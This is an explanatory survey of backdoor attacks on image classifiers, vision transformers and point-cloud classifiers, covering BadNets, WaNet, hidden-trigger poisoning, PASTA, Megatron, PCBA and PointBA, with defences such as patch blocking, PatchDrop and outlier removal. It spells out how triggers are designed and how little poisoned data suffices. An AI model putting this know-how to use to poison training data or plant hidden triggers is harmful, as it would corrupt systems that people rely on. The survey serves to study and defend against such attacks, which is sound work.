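# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models, point clouds, vision transformers, audio models and code models

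## What a backdoor attack is and how it works on images

A backdoor attack manipulates a machine-learning model's training data or weights so that the model misbehaves only when its input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants in response is the target output. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The name comes from conventional software, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) drew that comparison. That paper and *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) opened the field, and most of its vocabulary comes from them. Both dealt with image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

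Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly, after the model is trained, so that a model nobody has tampered with gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. Someone making an adversarial example has to search for a change that works, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first, such as a yellow Post-it note, and arranges for the model to learn it.

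Ordinary data poisoning also tampers with training, but it usually aims to make the model perform worse overall, which is noticeable. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which corrupting 10% of the data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. Testing that model on a few held-out images would have exposed the problem, whereas a backdoored model passes the same test.

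The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is less clear than their definitions suggest, because even models that nobody tampered with can contain something that works like a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph is enough to push a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, towards the label "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural triggers that flipped every tested cat image to "bird". A backdoor is therefore distinguished more by the fact that somebody planted it than by how the model behaves. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a rare natural feature.

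### BadNets, the model case

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one. The user tests the model on their own images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer tries to return a model that passes this test but contains a backdoor, without changing the architecture the user asked for.

The trainer does it by poisoning the training set. Later papers write the step as a masking formula, here in the form given by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*:

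x' = x(1 − m) + t·m

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the poisoned image. For a pasted trigger, m is a mask with the value 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so x' has the trigger's pixels where m is 1 and the original pixels everywhere else. The attacker then replaces the true label y with the target label y'. For example, a photograph of a horse with a small square in the corner is labelled "dog" in the training set.

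Training adjusts a single set of weights to minimise the sum of the error on clean examples with their true labels and the error on poisoned examples with the target label.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that was always dark in the original images. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and triggered digits missed the target label at most 0.09% of the time. In a variant that raised the label of every triggered digit by one, the network's first layer contained filters that appeared to detect only the trigger.

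In a harder test on traffic signs, the backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each the size of a Post-it note. The team also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it showed that a trigger added digitally during training can work as a physical object.

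Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. But for the detector backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious.

The backdoor also survived some retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. The trigger still made errors more likely, which is a weaker effect than controlling the label.

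### The three measurements, with numbers

In a hypothetical attack, the training set is the size of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. The attacker picks 500 images that do not show birds, pastes a small square on each and relabels them all "bird".

- The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 500 / 50,000 = 1%.
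- Clean performance comes from 10,000 untouched test images. Suppose the backdoored model classifies 9,400 of them correctly, which is 94.0%, and an honestly trained model 9,420, or 94.2%.
- For the attack success rate (ASR), the tester pastes the square on the 9,000 test images that do not show birds. If the model calls 8,730 of them "bird", the ASR is 8,730 / 9,000 = 97%.

The ASR leaves out the real birds, following the definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). This matters when there are few classes. A model with no backdoor would label most of the 1,000 triggered birds "bird" anyway, so counting all 10,000 images would give it an ASR of nearly 10%.

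Backdoor attacks can work at poisoning rates well below 1%. Turner and colleagues reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. To pass 90% ASR on a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images, Chen and colleagues needed 57 pictures of faces with a particular pair of sunglasses, or roughly one image in ten thousand.

### Why ordinary training learns the shortcut

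A model that classifies by content gets all 500 poisoned images wrong, because they show a horse, truck or frog but are labelled "bird". Standard training gives badly misclassified examples more influence on the next update. The square is the one feature that predicts the label on all 500, and it is very easy to fit because the same pixels appear in the same place every time. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple predictive features before complex ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses this tendency, known as simplicity bias, to explain why triggers are learned so fast. Learning to detect the square adds almost no error on the other 49,500 images, because they don't contain it.

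The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Turner and colleagues pasted the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class and kept their correct labels. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class (1,250 images), the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model could classify these images by their content, without using the trigger as a shortcut. When the team first distorted the images to make their content harder to classify, the attack worked. During training, the error on those images stayed low with the trigger and high without it, as expected if the model relied on the trigger.

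In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically solved a simplified case exactly, in which one artificial neuron with a linear part and a quadratic part is trained on two clusters of points. The attacker shifts a fraction of one cluster in a trigger direction and relabels those points. The quadratic part has zero weight when the training data is clean, but poisoning gives it a nonzero weight, and it then acts as a trigger detector.

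As a result, accuracy on clean points changes only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so poisoning a small fraction barely affects it. The trigger can also be fainter than a linear analysis would predict. If the attacker cuts the poisoned fraction a hundredfold, keeping the same ASR requires a trigger ten times stronger for a purely linear model (the required strength grows as the inverse square root of the fraction), but only about three times stronger for the neuron with the quadratic part (the inverse fourth root).

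Seddik and Seddik analyze a single neuron, which is much simpler than a deep network, and they assume that its quadratic part already points in the trigger direction. Most of their image experiments use artificial points with the same means and spread as real image classes. But they also trained an actual network, once with its internal features frozen and once with the features free to adapt. The adaptive version needed a weaker trigger at every fraction of poisoned data they tried.

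A clean test set is therefore the wrong way to check for a backdoor. It contains no triggers, so however many images it has, it never activates the backdoor and measures only the behaviour that the attacker left alone. A backdoor can still show up on clean images if the attacker poisons too much of the data. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of one class, the model came to depend entirely on the trigger and failed on that class when the trigger was absent.

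### From pasted squares to ordinary objects

The square in the corner is a pasted trigger, a small pattern that replaces part of the image. A model learns it easily, but a person can also spot it easily, and much of the later work is aimed at making triggers harder to see while keeping them easy to learn.

Chen and colleagues instead blended the trigger into the whole image, using the same masking formula with m set to a small constant. With m = 0.1, a grey pixel of brightness 0.40 under a white trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, a change few people would notice. Their triggers included a Hello Kitty picture and random noise, and 115 poisoned images were enough for an ASR above 80%.

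Blending adds foreign content to an image, whereas *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the whole image very slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. This is a transformation trigger, a change applied to the entire input instead of an added pattern. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model reached 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% ASR. Forty people who had been told how each attack works tried to tell altered images from genuine ones. They were wrong 28% of the time with the warp and at most 7.7% of the time with earlier triggers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The warp still worked when a phone camera was pointed at images on a screen, with an ASR of 96% on 50 triggered images.

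In the WaNet experiments, models trained on warped images without an extra training step learned to recognise faint pixel artefacts left by the warping rather than the warp itself. They scored about as well as models trained with the step, but Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for small pasted triggers, detected them. The extra step removed the dependence on artefacts, and the resulting models passed the defence. A high ASR therefore does not prove that a model has learned the trigger its attacker intended.

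All the attacks described so far alter every poisoned image in the same way. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a separate network instead hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. The poisoned images share the hidden string but no fixed pattern of pixels, which weakens defences that look for a single pattern that works on every image.

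The trigger can also be a natural part of the scene. The sunglasses in the face-recognition attack were an early example, although the experimenters pasted them in digitally. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a dataset of 3,205 unedited photographs of ten volunteers, with seven everyday objects as triggers. Taking such photographs is slow, but *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found that public image collections already contain suitable objects next to suitable subjects, so an attacker would only have to change labels.

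### Wrong labels, right labels, and who the attacker is

BadNets relies on dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels that a person inspecting the data may notice. Turner and colleagues mixed 100 such images into a set of 50,000 and ranked all the images by how badly each fitted a small classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones. Inspecting those 300 would miss most of the poisoned images, but finding several horses and trucks labelled "bird" would probably be enough to reveal the attack.

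In clean-label poisoning, every label matches what the example appears to show. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats on pictures of cats, kept the label "cat", and found that a hat on another image then shifted the prediction towards "cat". According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower ASR, as expected from the account of shortcuts above. Turner and colleagues narrowed the gap with distorted images, 75 of which gave an ASR above 50% for half the classes.

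The same experiments used augmentation, which randomly changes training examples to help a model generalise. Random flips and crops made a trigger in one corner almost useless. A trigger designed to survive them worked better with augmentation than without it, perhaps because the harder task made the model rely more on the shortcut.

A backdoor can be planted by a data contributor or a model publisher. A data contributor can only add or alter training examples. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) adds a stranger who posts poisoned images online for someone to collect, and an outside firm that labels data. A data contributor may train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model, to design the poison. The distortions in the clean-label experiments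 were made this way. A model publisher trains or edits the model and then distributes it, and so controls everything until the model is downloaded.

The original BadNets attacker published the model but used a method available to someone who only contributes training data. WaNet also assumed an attacker who publishes the model, with full control of training. Yet Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, let the attacker change only the training data and still measured an ASR of 99.92% for WaNet's image warp on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. Control of training therefore seems to have helped hide the warp more than it helped the attack succeed.

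Other kinds of model have different inputs and outputs, so for each attack it helps to ask where the trigger enters, what the model outputs in response, and who presents the trigger. In BadNets, the trigger enters through the pixels, or through a sticker in front of the camera, and the model outputs a wrong label. In most image attacks the attacker presents the trigger, but an ordinary user can also set off a backdoor without knowing that it exists. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers, such as a car in a rare colour or a certain combination of words, that can appear in an input the attacker has never touched.

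## A pasted trigger in vision transformers

The classifiers in the early backdoor experiments were convolutional networks. These slide small filters over the image, each covering a few neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine the results over larger and larger areas. The network therefore combines information from opposite corners of the image only in its deep layers. A vision transformer, a design adapted from language models, can combine information from all parts of the image from its first layer on.

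The standard version, ViT, cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The same learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds information about the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the classification token, at the start of the sequence, and uses this token's output from the last layer to predict the label.

In between, the patches exchange information through self-attention. For each patch the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches, which gives a score for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The patch's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

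Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, d is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax converts scores into weights. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and a transformer stacks many layers.

Softmax can concentrate nearly all the attention weight on one patch. If the classification token gives all 196 patches the same score, each gets about 0.5% of the weight (ignoring the token's attention to itself). If one patch scores 8 and the other 195 score 0, that patch gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195), or about 94%. A trigger that fits in one patch could therefore dominate a layer's output from anywhere in the image. Researchers disagree about whether this makes transformers easier or harder to backdoor than convolutional networks.

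### Hidden-trigger poisoning and the blocking defence

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) tried BadNets and a stealthier method called hidden-trigger poisoning. The attacker posts images online for the victim to download. In hidden-trigger poisoning, the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, carry the correct label and do not show the trigger.

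Suppose the attacker wants mountain bikes with a trigger to come out as iPods. They take a photograph s of a mountain bike and paste the trigger on it, which gives s̃. They also take a photograph t of an iPod. Then they search for a third image, z, that looks like the iPod but produces nearly the same internal features as the triggered bike:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The function f gives the network's features for an image, and the condition limits how far any pixel of z may differ from the same pixel of t. When the victim trains on z with the label "iPod", the classifier learns to associate those features with iPods. If the attacker later pastes the real trigger onto an image of a mountain bike, the network produces the same features, even though the trigger was never in the training data.

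For each pair of classes, Subramanya and colleagues made 600 poisoned images, which is 0.05% of ImageNet. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the final linear layer. This helps the attack, because further training could make the features of the poisoned image z and the triggered image less similar.

The ASR on ViT-Base, a mid-sized ViT, averaged 61.4% over ten randomly chosen class pairs. It ranged from 32% for can openers misclassified as cockatoos to 84% for electric locomotives misclassified as tiger beetles. Each rate covers only triggered images from the pair's source class. Clean accuracy fell only from 79.09% to 79.04%. BadNets, which uses a visible trigger and wrong labels, reached an ASR of 69.6% on the same model.

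The team also found that they could often locate and remove the trigger in images given to a transformer. Their blocking defence classifies an image and computes a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the prediction. It then puts a black square over the hottest spot and classifies the image again. For transformers, the heatmap combines the attention weights with the gradients of the predicted class's score.

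| Model | Type | ASR, no defence | ASR, blocking | Clean accuracy, no defence → blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT | transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% → 74.2% |
| PatchConv | convolutions plus attention | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | convolutional | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% |
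| ResNet50 | convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |

Blocking fails on the convolutional networks because the black square lands in the wrong place. Subramanya and colleagues measured the overlap between the square and the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.47 for ViT-Base but only 0.04 for ResNet50. They tried three heatmap methods on ResNet18 and none lowered the ASR, so one bad method is unlikely to explain the failure. But they used a fourth method on the transformers, so the comparison varies both the method and the architecture.

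On ViT-Base, blocking also raised the share of triggered images assigned to their true class from 21.4% to 66%. The defence needs two passes per image and assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. That estimate could be fairly rough. When the trigger was 30 pixels wide, almost every square between 10 and 70 pixels wide gave a lower ASR than no defence. Blocking out regions during training as well lowered the ASR to 12.6% and recovered some of the lost clean accuracy.

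### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues assumed a much less restricted attacker, a data contributor who could assign wrong labels and poison up to 10% of the training set. The victim then fine-tuned a pretrained model on that set. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. BadNets reached an ASR of 96.5% to 98.5% on ViT, slightly above the 94.3% to 97.2% on ResNet18. WaNet, which warps the image, reached at least 99.7% on ViT. The warp may have reduced accuracy on clean TinyImageNet images, where the WaNet model scored 77.5% and the BadNets model 86.5%.

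Doan and colleagues then altered the test images with PatchDrop, which removes randomly chosen patches, and PatchShuffle, which rearranges them. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, ViT still classified clean images well with almost half the content removed, but the ASR of BadNets fell sharply after much smaller losses. The team also tested ReFool, which blends a trigger resembling a reflection in glass across the whole image. Shuffling the patches ruined ViT's accuracy on clean images but barely lowered ReFool's ASR, since every patch still contains part of the reflection.

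The detector repeats both operations many times on each input and counts how often the label changes. It flags an input if its label changes unusually often under PatchDrop or unusually rarely under PatchShuffle, compared with a small set of clean images.

A made-up example shows why repetition helps. Suppose the trigger sits inside one of 64 patches and each trial drops six of them. A single trial removes the trigger about 9% of the time, but over 20 trials the chance of removing it at least once is about 86%. The object in a clean image usually covers many patches, so dropping six should rarely change the predicted label.

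On ViT, the detector caught 90% to 96% of BadNets inputs. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on the traffic signs and 35% on TinyImageNet, although the paper's text gives a false-alarm rate below 3%. It caught 84% to 91% of ReFool inputs, with a false-alarm rate between 4% and 17%. The detector was less reliable on convolutional networks, where in the worst case it caught 5% of ReFool inputs.

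A defender who trains the model can also use the detector to clean the training set. When Doan and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained ViT, the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, roughly chance with ten classes, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.9%. The same procedure lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by about 4.5 points, because the detector discarded many clean images.

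### Do image attacks transfer poorly?

Several later papers present transformers as hard targets for attacks designed on convolutional networks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, write that such attacks may be less effective on transformers, which they call more robust in many cases. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) write in *MEGATRON* that applying these attacks directly gives a relatively low attack success rate (ASR). Both papers cite Subramanya and colleagues, who reported a higher ASR on ViT-Base (61.4%) than on ResNet50 (34.8%). A related paper, *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), also calls WaNet's ASR on transformers relatively low.

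Four groups have run some of the same attacks on transformers. The ranges below cover the different datasets, and those for Doan and colleagues also cover a second transformer, DeiT.

| Experiments by | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues | 69.6% | 61.4% | – |
| Doan and colleagues | 96–98% | – | 98–100% |
| Gong and colleagues | 92–100% | 78–87% | 5–20% |
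| Liu and colleagues | 98–100% | 70–83% | 92–100% |

The results vary partly because only some attacks change the labels. Whenever the same group tried both methods, BadNets, which uses wrong labels, beat the hidden-trigger attack, which keeps them correct, by 8 points in Subramanya and colleagues' experiment and by 9 to 30 points in the others. Correct labels also weaken attacks on convolutional networks, so this gap is little evidence of anything specific to transformers.

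BadNets reached only 69.6% in one study and over 90% in the other three. Labels cannot explain this gap, and a more likely reason is how much of the model the victim trained. Subramanya and colleagues state that they trained only the final layer for the hidden trigger, and they probably did the same for BadNets. A final layer can only reweight existing features, whereas fine-tuning can build a new feature that detects the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues' attacker also had far fewer poisoned images than Doan and colleagues' attacker. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base on ImageNet and measured an ASR of 99.93% for BadNets, so ImageNet itself is not the obstacle. None of the four studies changes how much of the model is trained while holding everything else fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

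One group's results for WaNet disagree badly with those of two others. When Gong and colleagues let the trigger work on images from any class, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.07%, which is about chance, so the model had apparently not learned the backdoor. Because the other two groups got the warp to work on the same kind of model, a problem with this implementation seems more likely than a general resistance of transformers to warping.

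The claim of poor transfer is therefore too broad. BadNets works very well on a transformer when the attacker can choose the labels and the victim fine-tunes the model. Attacks that keep the correct labels are less effective, and a trigger designed for transformers can improve them the most.

### Triggers designed to attract attention

The triggers described so far were random squares or general image changes. An attacker with access to a transformer can instead adjust the trigger's pixels to maximize the weight self-attention gives them. Three early attacks do this in different circumstances.

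In DBIA, the attacker has a trained transformer but not its training data. As Subramanya and colleagues describe it, the attacker optimises a trigger to draw the most attention, pastes it on images from a substitute dataset, and fine-tunes the model on them. BadViT uses a trigger exactly the size of one patch, optimised to draw attention in any image. A variant limits the trigger's strength to make it less visible.

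TrojViT tampers with the model's stored parameters. The attacker ranks image patches by their influence on the prediction, trains a trigger to draw the model's attention, and implants the backdoor by changing vulnerable bits in memory. An extra step keeps the number of changed bits small.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, all three reached an ASR of at least 99.6% on four datasets. Plain BadNets already reached 97.8% to 99.9% on the same datasets, so a trigger designed to draw attention could raise ASR only slightly.

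The gain is clearer with correct labels. In Megatron, an attack by Gong and colleagues, the attacker contributes data but cannot change labels and does not know the victim's model. The attacker trains a surrogate transformer and optimises the trigger on it to make the last attention layer respond to a triggered image as it does to an image of the target class, and to concentrate attention on an area around the trigger. The attacker then hides the trigger in correctly labelled images with a method like the one Subramanya and colleagues used.

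With a random trigger, this procedure gave an ASR of 42% to 52%. Using the first goal alone raised the ASR to between 89% and 93%, and using both goals raised it to about 96%. These tests used a ViT-Base as the surrogate and a DeiT as the victim. The ASR was lower against two other transformers, between 79% and 92%. Megatron also needs a lot of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 78% at a poisoning rate of 2% and 94% at 10%.

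An attack designed around a transformer's attention does not always succeed because of that design. Guo and colleagues slightly darken and thicken dark details ("erode" them, in image-processing terms) where the attention layer's gradients are highest, and give the images wrong labels. Their attack success rate (ASR) was at least 95% on three datasets. But eroding randomly chosen pixels worked better in two of three set-ups, and only slightly worse in the third (90.5% against 94.8%). Adding a small constant signal to the image, which a model of any architecture can learn, helped far more than targeting attention did, raising the ASR of the attention-guided version from 70% to 89%.

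### Moving the trigger to another patch

In the BadNets experiments on convolutional networks, the trigger usually appeared in the same place in training and testing. Megatron still works when the trigger moves somewhat. When Gong and colleagues shifted the trigger within an area of eight patches around its training position, the attack success rate fell from about 96% to about 85%.

Liu and colleagues studied the effect of trigger position before they built their own attack, PASTA. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on ImageNet with a trigger the size of one patch, always in the same patch, and then tested the trigger in each of the 196 patches. A trigger that replaced the central patch during training worked almost everywhere, with an average ASR of 99.30%. A fainter trigger, added to the pixels of the central patch, averaged 79.76%. They call this spread to other patches the trigger radiating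 effect.

The trigger's effect depends on its strength and position. For triggers added at the centre, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 67.01% for the faintest to 98.89% for the strongest. Triggers were least effective in the corner patches. A faint trigger trained in the top-left patch worked well only along that patch's row and column. Alternating between two training positions raised the average ASR by about 10 points, except when both were corners.

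Liu and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which links distant patches. The way a transformer converts patches to vectors may also contribute. It applies the same linear map to every patch, so a trigger that fills a whole patch adds the same thing to that patch's vector wherever the attacker puts it, apart from the position information. The tests moved the trigger only by whole patches, so they do not show what happens when it straddles a patch boundary.

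For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 trigger. Its average ASR across 900 positions was around 10%, and a shift of a few pixels was enough to break the attack. But this comparison changes much more than the architecture:

| | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels |
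| Trigger | 16 × 16 pixels | 3 × 3 pixels |
| Starting point | pretrained ViT | small network of five layers |
| Each shift | 16 pixels | 1 pixel |

A follow-up test on a pretrained ResNet-18 with ImageNet removes two of these differences. The average ASR was still only 5.04% for a 3 × 3 trigger and 7.52% for a 9 × 9 one, which makes a real difference between the architectures more plausible. However, the triggers were still smaller than the transformer's and moved one pixel at a time. The team also trained them only in the top-left corner, where the faint trigger had spread poorly on the transformer too.

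Not every pasted trigger works across positions on a transformer. In the paper's main comparison, BadNets with a patch-sized trigger succeeded on ViT at its training position, but its success rate averaged only 1.2% to 14.5% across all positions. The training position and the trigger's strength, which both mattered in the earlier tests, may explain the gap. BadViT's strong, optimised trigger averaged at least 99.8%.

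PASTA aims for the same reach with a trigger that people can hardly see. The attacker publishes the model and has full control of its training, which alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. The procedure rewards a high ASR and penalises visible changes to the image and changes to the model's attention map. When the trigger appeared in nine different patches during training, the ASR averaged 99.13% over all positions and four datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 77.34% to 73.38% on ImageNet. It changed by less than one point on the other three datasets, rising slightly on CIFAR-100.

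Liu and colleagues also retested the two transformer defences. Blocking worked well against BadNets, cutting its ASR to between 2% and 34%, but hardly affected DBIA and TrojViT, which kept an ASR of at least 94%. PASTA kept an ASR of 56% to 97% with the trigger in one fixed patch, and nearly 100% in its most resistant form.

The detector based on PatchDrop and PatchShuffle did much worse in later tests than in its original ones. Doan and colleagues had caught at least 90% of BadNets inputs on ViT, but Liu and colleagues caught at most 3.4%, which was lower than the 9% to 10% of clean images the detector flagged. Gong and colleagues also found it weak against Megatron, whose ASR stayed between 81% and 100%. The trigger size, the number of patches dropped and the choice of thresholds could affect the outcome, so a defender would need to test the detector on their own model before relying on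 it.

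## Added points, rotation and deformation in point-cloud classifiers

A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates (x, y, z), that together trace the surface of an object. Unlike the images used with convolutional networks and vision transformers, it has no pixel grid. Researchers get point clouds from depth cameras, from LiDAR scanners (which measure distance with laser pulses), or by sampling points from computer-drawn models. ModelNet40, a standard test set, has 12,311 such models in 40 classes, and experimenters usually sample 1,024 points from each model. ModelNet10 is a subset with ten classes, and KITTI contains LiDAR scans of real streets.

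The points in a point cloud have no order, so shuffling them does not change the object. The 17th point of one chair is unrelated to the 17th point of another. The masking formula for pasted triggers has no direct counterpart here, because no position in the list corresponds to the lower right corner of an image.

PointNet, the classifier on which many later ones build, handles the lack of order with max pooling. It applies the same small network h to every point separately, which turns the coordinates into a list of features. For each feature, it keeps only the highest value found at any point:

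F(X) = max h(x), taken over all points x in X

Suppose an object has three points, and h gives them the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The pooled result is (0.7, 0.9), whatever order the points are in. The third point contributes nothing to this result, so removing it would not change the prediction.

If someone adds a set of points V to the object, the pooled features become

F(X ∪ V) = max(F(X), F(V))

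Adding a point with the features (0.3, 1.5) would change the result above to (0.7, 1.5). It would also raise the second feature to 1.5 for any other object where that feature was lower. The same set of added points can therefore give very different objects the same signal, much as a pasted square does for images.

### A cluster of added points

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, called PCBA in later papers, that adds a cluster of points V = {uᵢ + c} to a point cloud X, producing X ∪ V. The offsets uᵢ set the cluster's shape, and c sets its location. The team also considered deleting or moving existing points, but those changes depend on the object, which makes it hard to give all the poisoned examples a common pattern. An added cluster could also be a physical object, such as a ball that a pedestrian carries, although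 the clusters in these experiments were digital.

The attacker is a data contributor who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training data. They collect a small dataset and train a surrogate PointNet on it. They then use the surrogate to search for c, the location closest to the objects at which an extra point makes the surrogate slightly more likely to predict the target class. The poisoned examples all come from one source class and carry the wrong label, for instance chairs labelled "toilet".

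Xiang and colleagues ran 36 attacks, with nine class pairs and four cluster shapes, against three types of classifier: PointNet, its successor PointNet++, and DGCNN, which links each point to its neighbours. The ASR was at least 87% in every case. For ModelNet40, they added 15 poisoned examples to 8,843 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.17%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of unpoisoned models.

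The location of the added points mattered more than their shape. On ModelNet40, the average ASR for PointNet ranged only from 94.0% to 96.0% across the four shapes, even though three of them placed the points at random and so differed from one example to the next. The team then tried 50 random locations for the chair-to-toilet attack, all at the same average distance from the chairs as the chosen one. The best reached an ASR of 91.0%, compared with 94.0% for the chosen location, and some had a low ASR. A random location can therefore work almost as well as one chosen with the surrogate, whose main benefit is reliability. Max pooling may explain why shape matters so little, because the points of a small cluster have nearly the same coordinates and h gives them nearly the same features however they are arranged.

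The same experiments show how much an attacker gains from access to the training data. Xiang and colleagues also made adversarial examples by adding 32 points to each test object in positions that fooled the surrogate. Their success rate against PointNet++ and DGCNN models trained on clean data was at most 45%, and often close to zero. One likely reason is that two networks keep different points when they pool, so a point that matters to the surrogate may have no effect on the victim's model. A backdoor avoids this problem because the victim's own model learns to respond to the cluster.

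### A ball and a tilt

In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested two triggers that work on objects of any class. The first replaces at most 5% of the object's points with a small ball of points near the object. The second, a transformation trigger, rotates the whole object by 10° about one axis. With wrong labels and a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was at least 97.0% for the ball and at least 93.1% for the rotation across three datasets and four types of classifier.

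The rotation moves every point but preserves the distances between them, so the shape stays the same. It can act as a trigger only because the objects in these datasets are aligned. If every chair stands upright and faces the same way, a chair turned by 10° is unusual.

Li and colleagues also made a clean-label version of the ball attack, based on the idea behind Turner and colleagues' distorted images. They first turned each object of the target class to a pose that a clean model found hard to recognise, then added the ball. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the ball alone gave an ASR of 23.8%, a random turn raised it to 40.2%, and a turn chosen using the clean model raised it to 53.8%. Across all datasets and classifiers, the ASR ranged from 47% to 83%.

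This attack can poison only examples of the target class, so it works poorly when that class is small. On ModelNet10, the attack success rate was 23.1% when the target was bathtubs, which make up 2.7% of the dataset, and 64.5% when it was chairs, which make up 22.2%.

### How outlier removal deletes the ball

Statistical outlier removal is a common way to remove stray points from raw scans. It computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the points with the largest average distances.

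In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) applied a filter to the training data that compared each point with 30 neighbours and deleted the 100 most isolated points. Their trigger was a ball of about ten points, separated from the object by a gap. At least 21 of the 30 neighbours of any point in the ball therefore had to be on the object, which made the ball's points look isolated. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 17.2%.

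Li and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. In their tests, the filter hardly affected the ball until it used 20 neighbours, and even then the ASR dropped by only about 8%. The settings can explain much of this disagreement. When a filter uses only a few neighbours, they all lie inside the ball, so the ball appears as dense as any other surface.

The number of deleted points also matters. Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, tested a spherical trigger that made up 1% of the cloud, or about ten of 1,024 points. A filter using 15 neighbours cut the ASR to 19.0% when it deleted ten points but left it at 100% when it deleted eight, apparently because two leftover points were enough to trigger the backdoor. Deleting ten points had no effect when the trigger consisted of two spheres.

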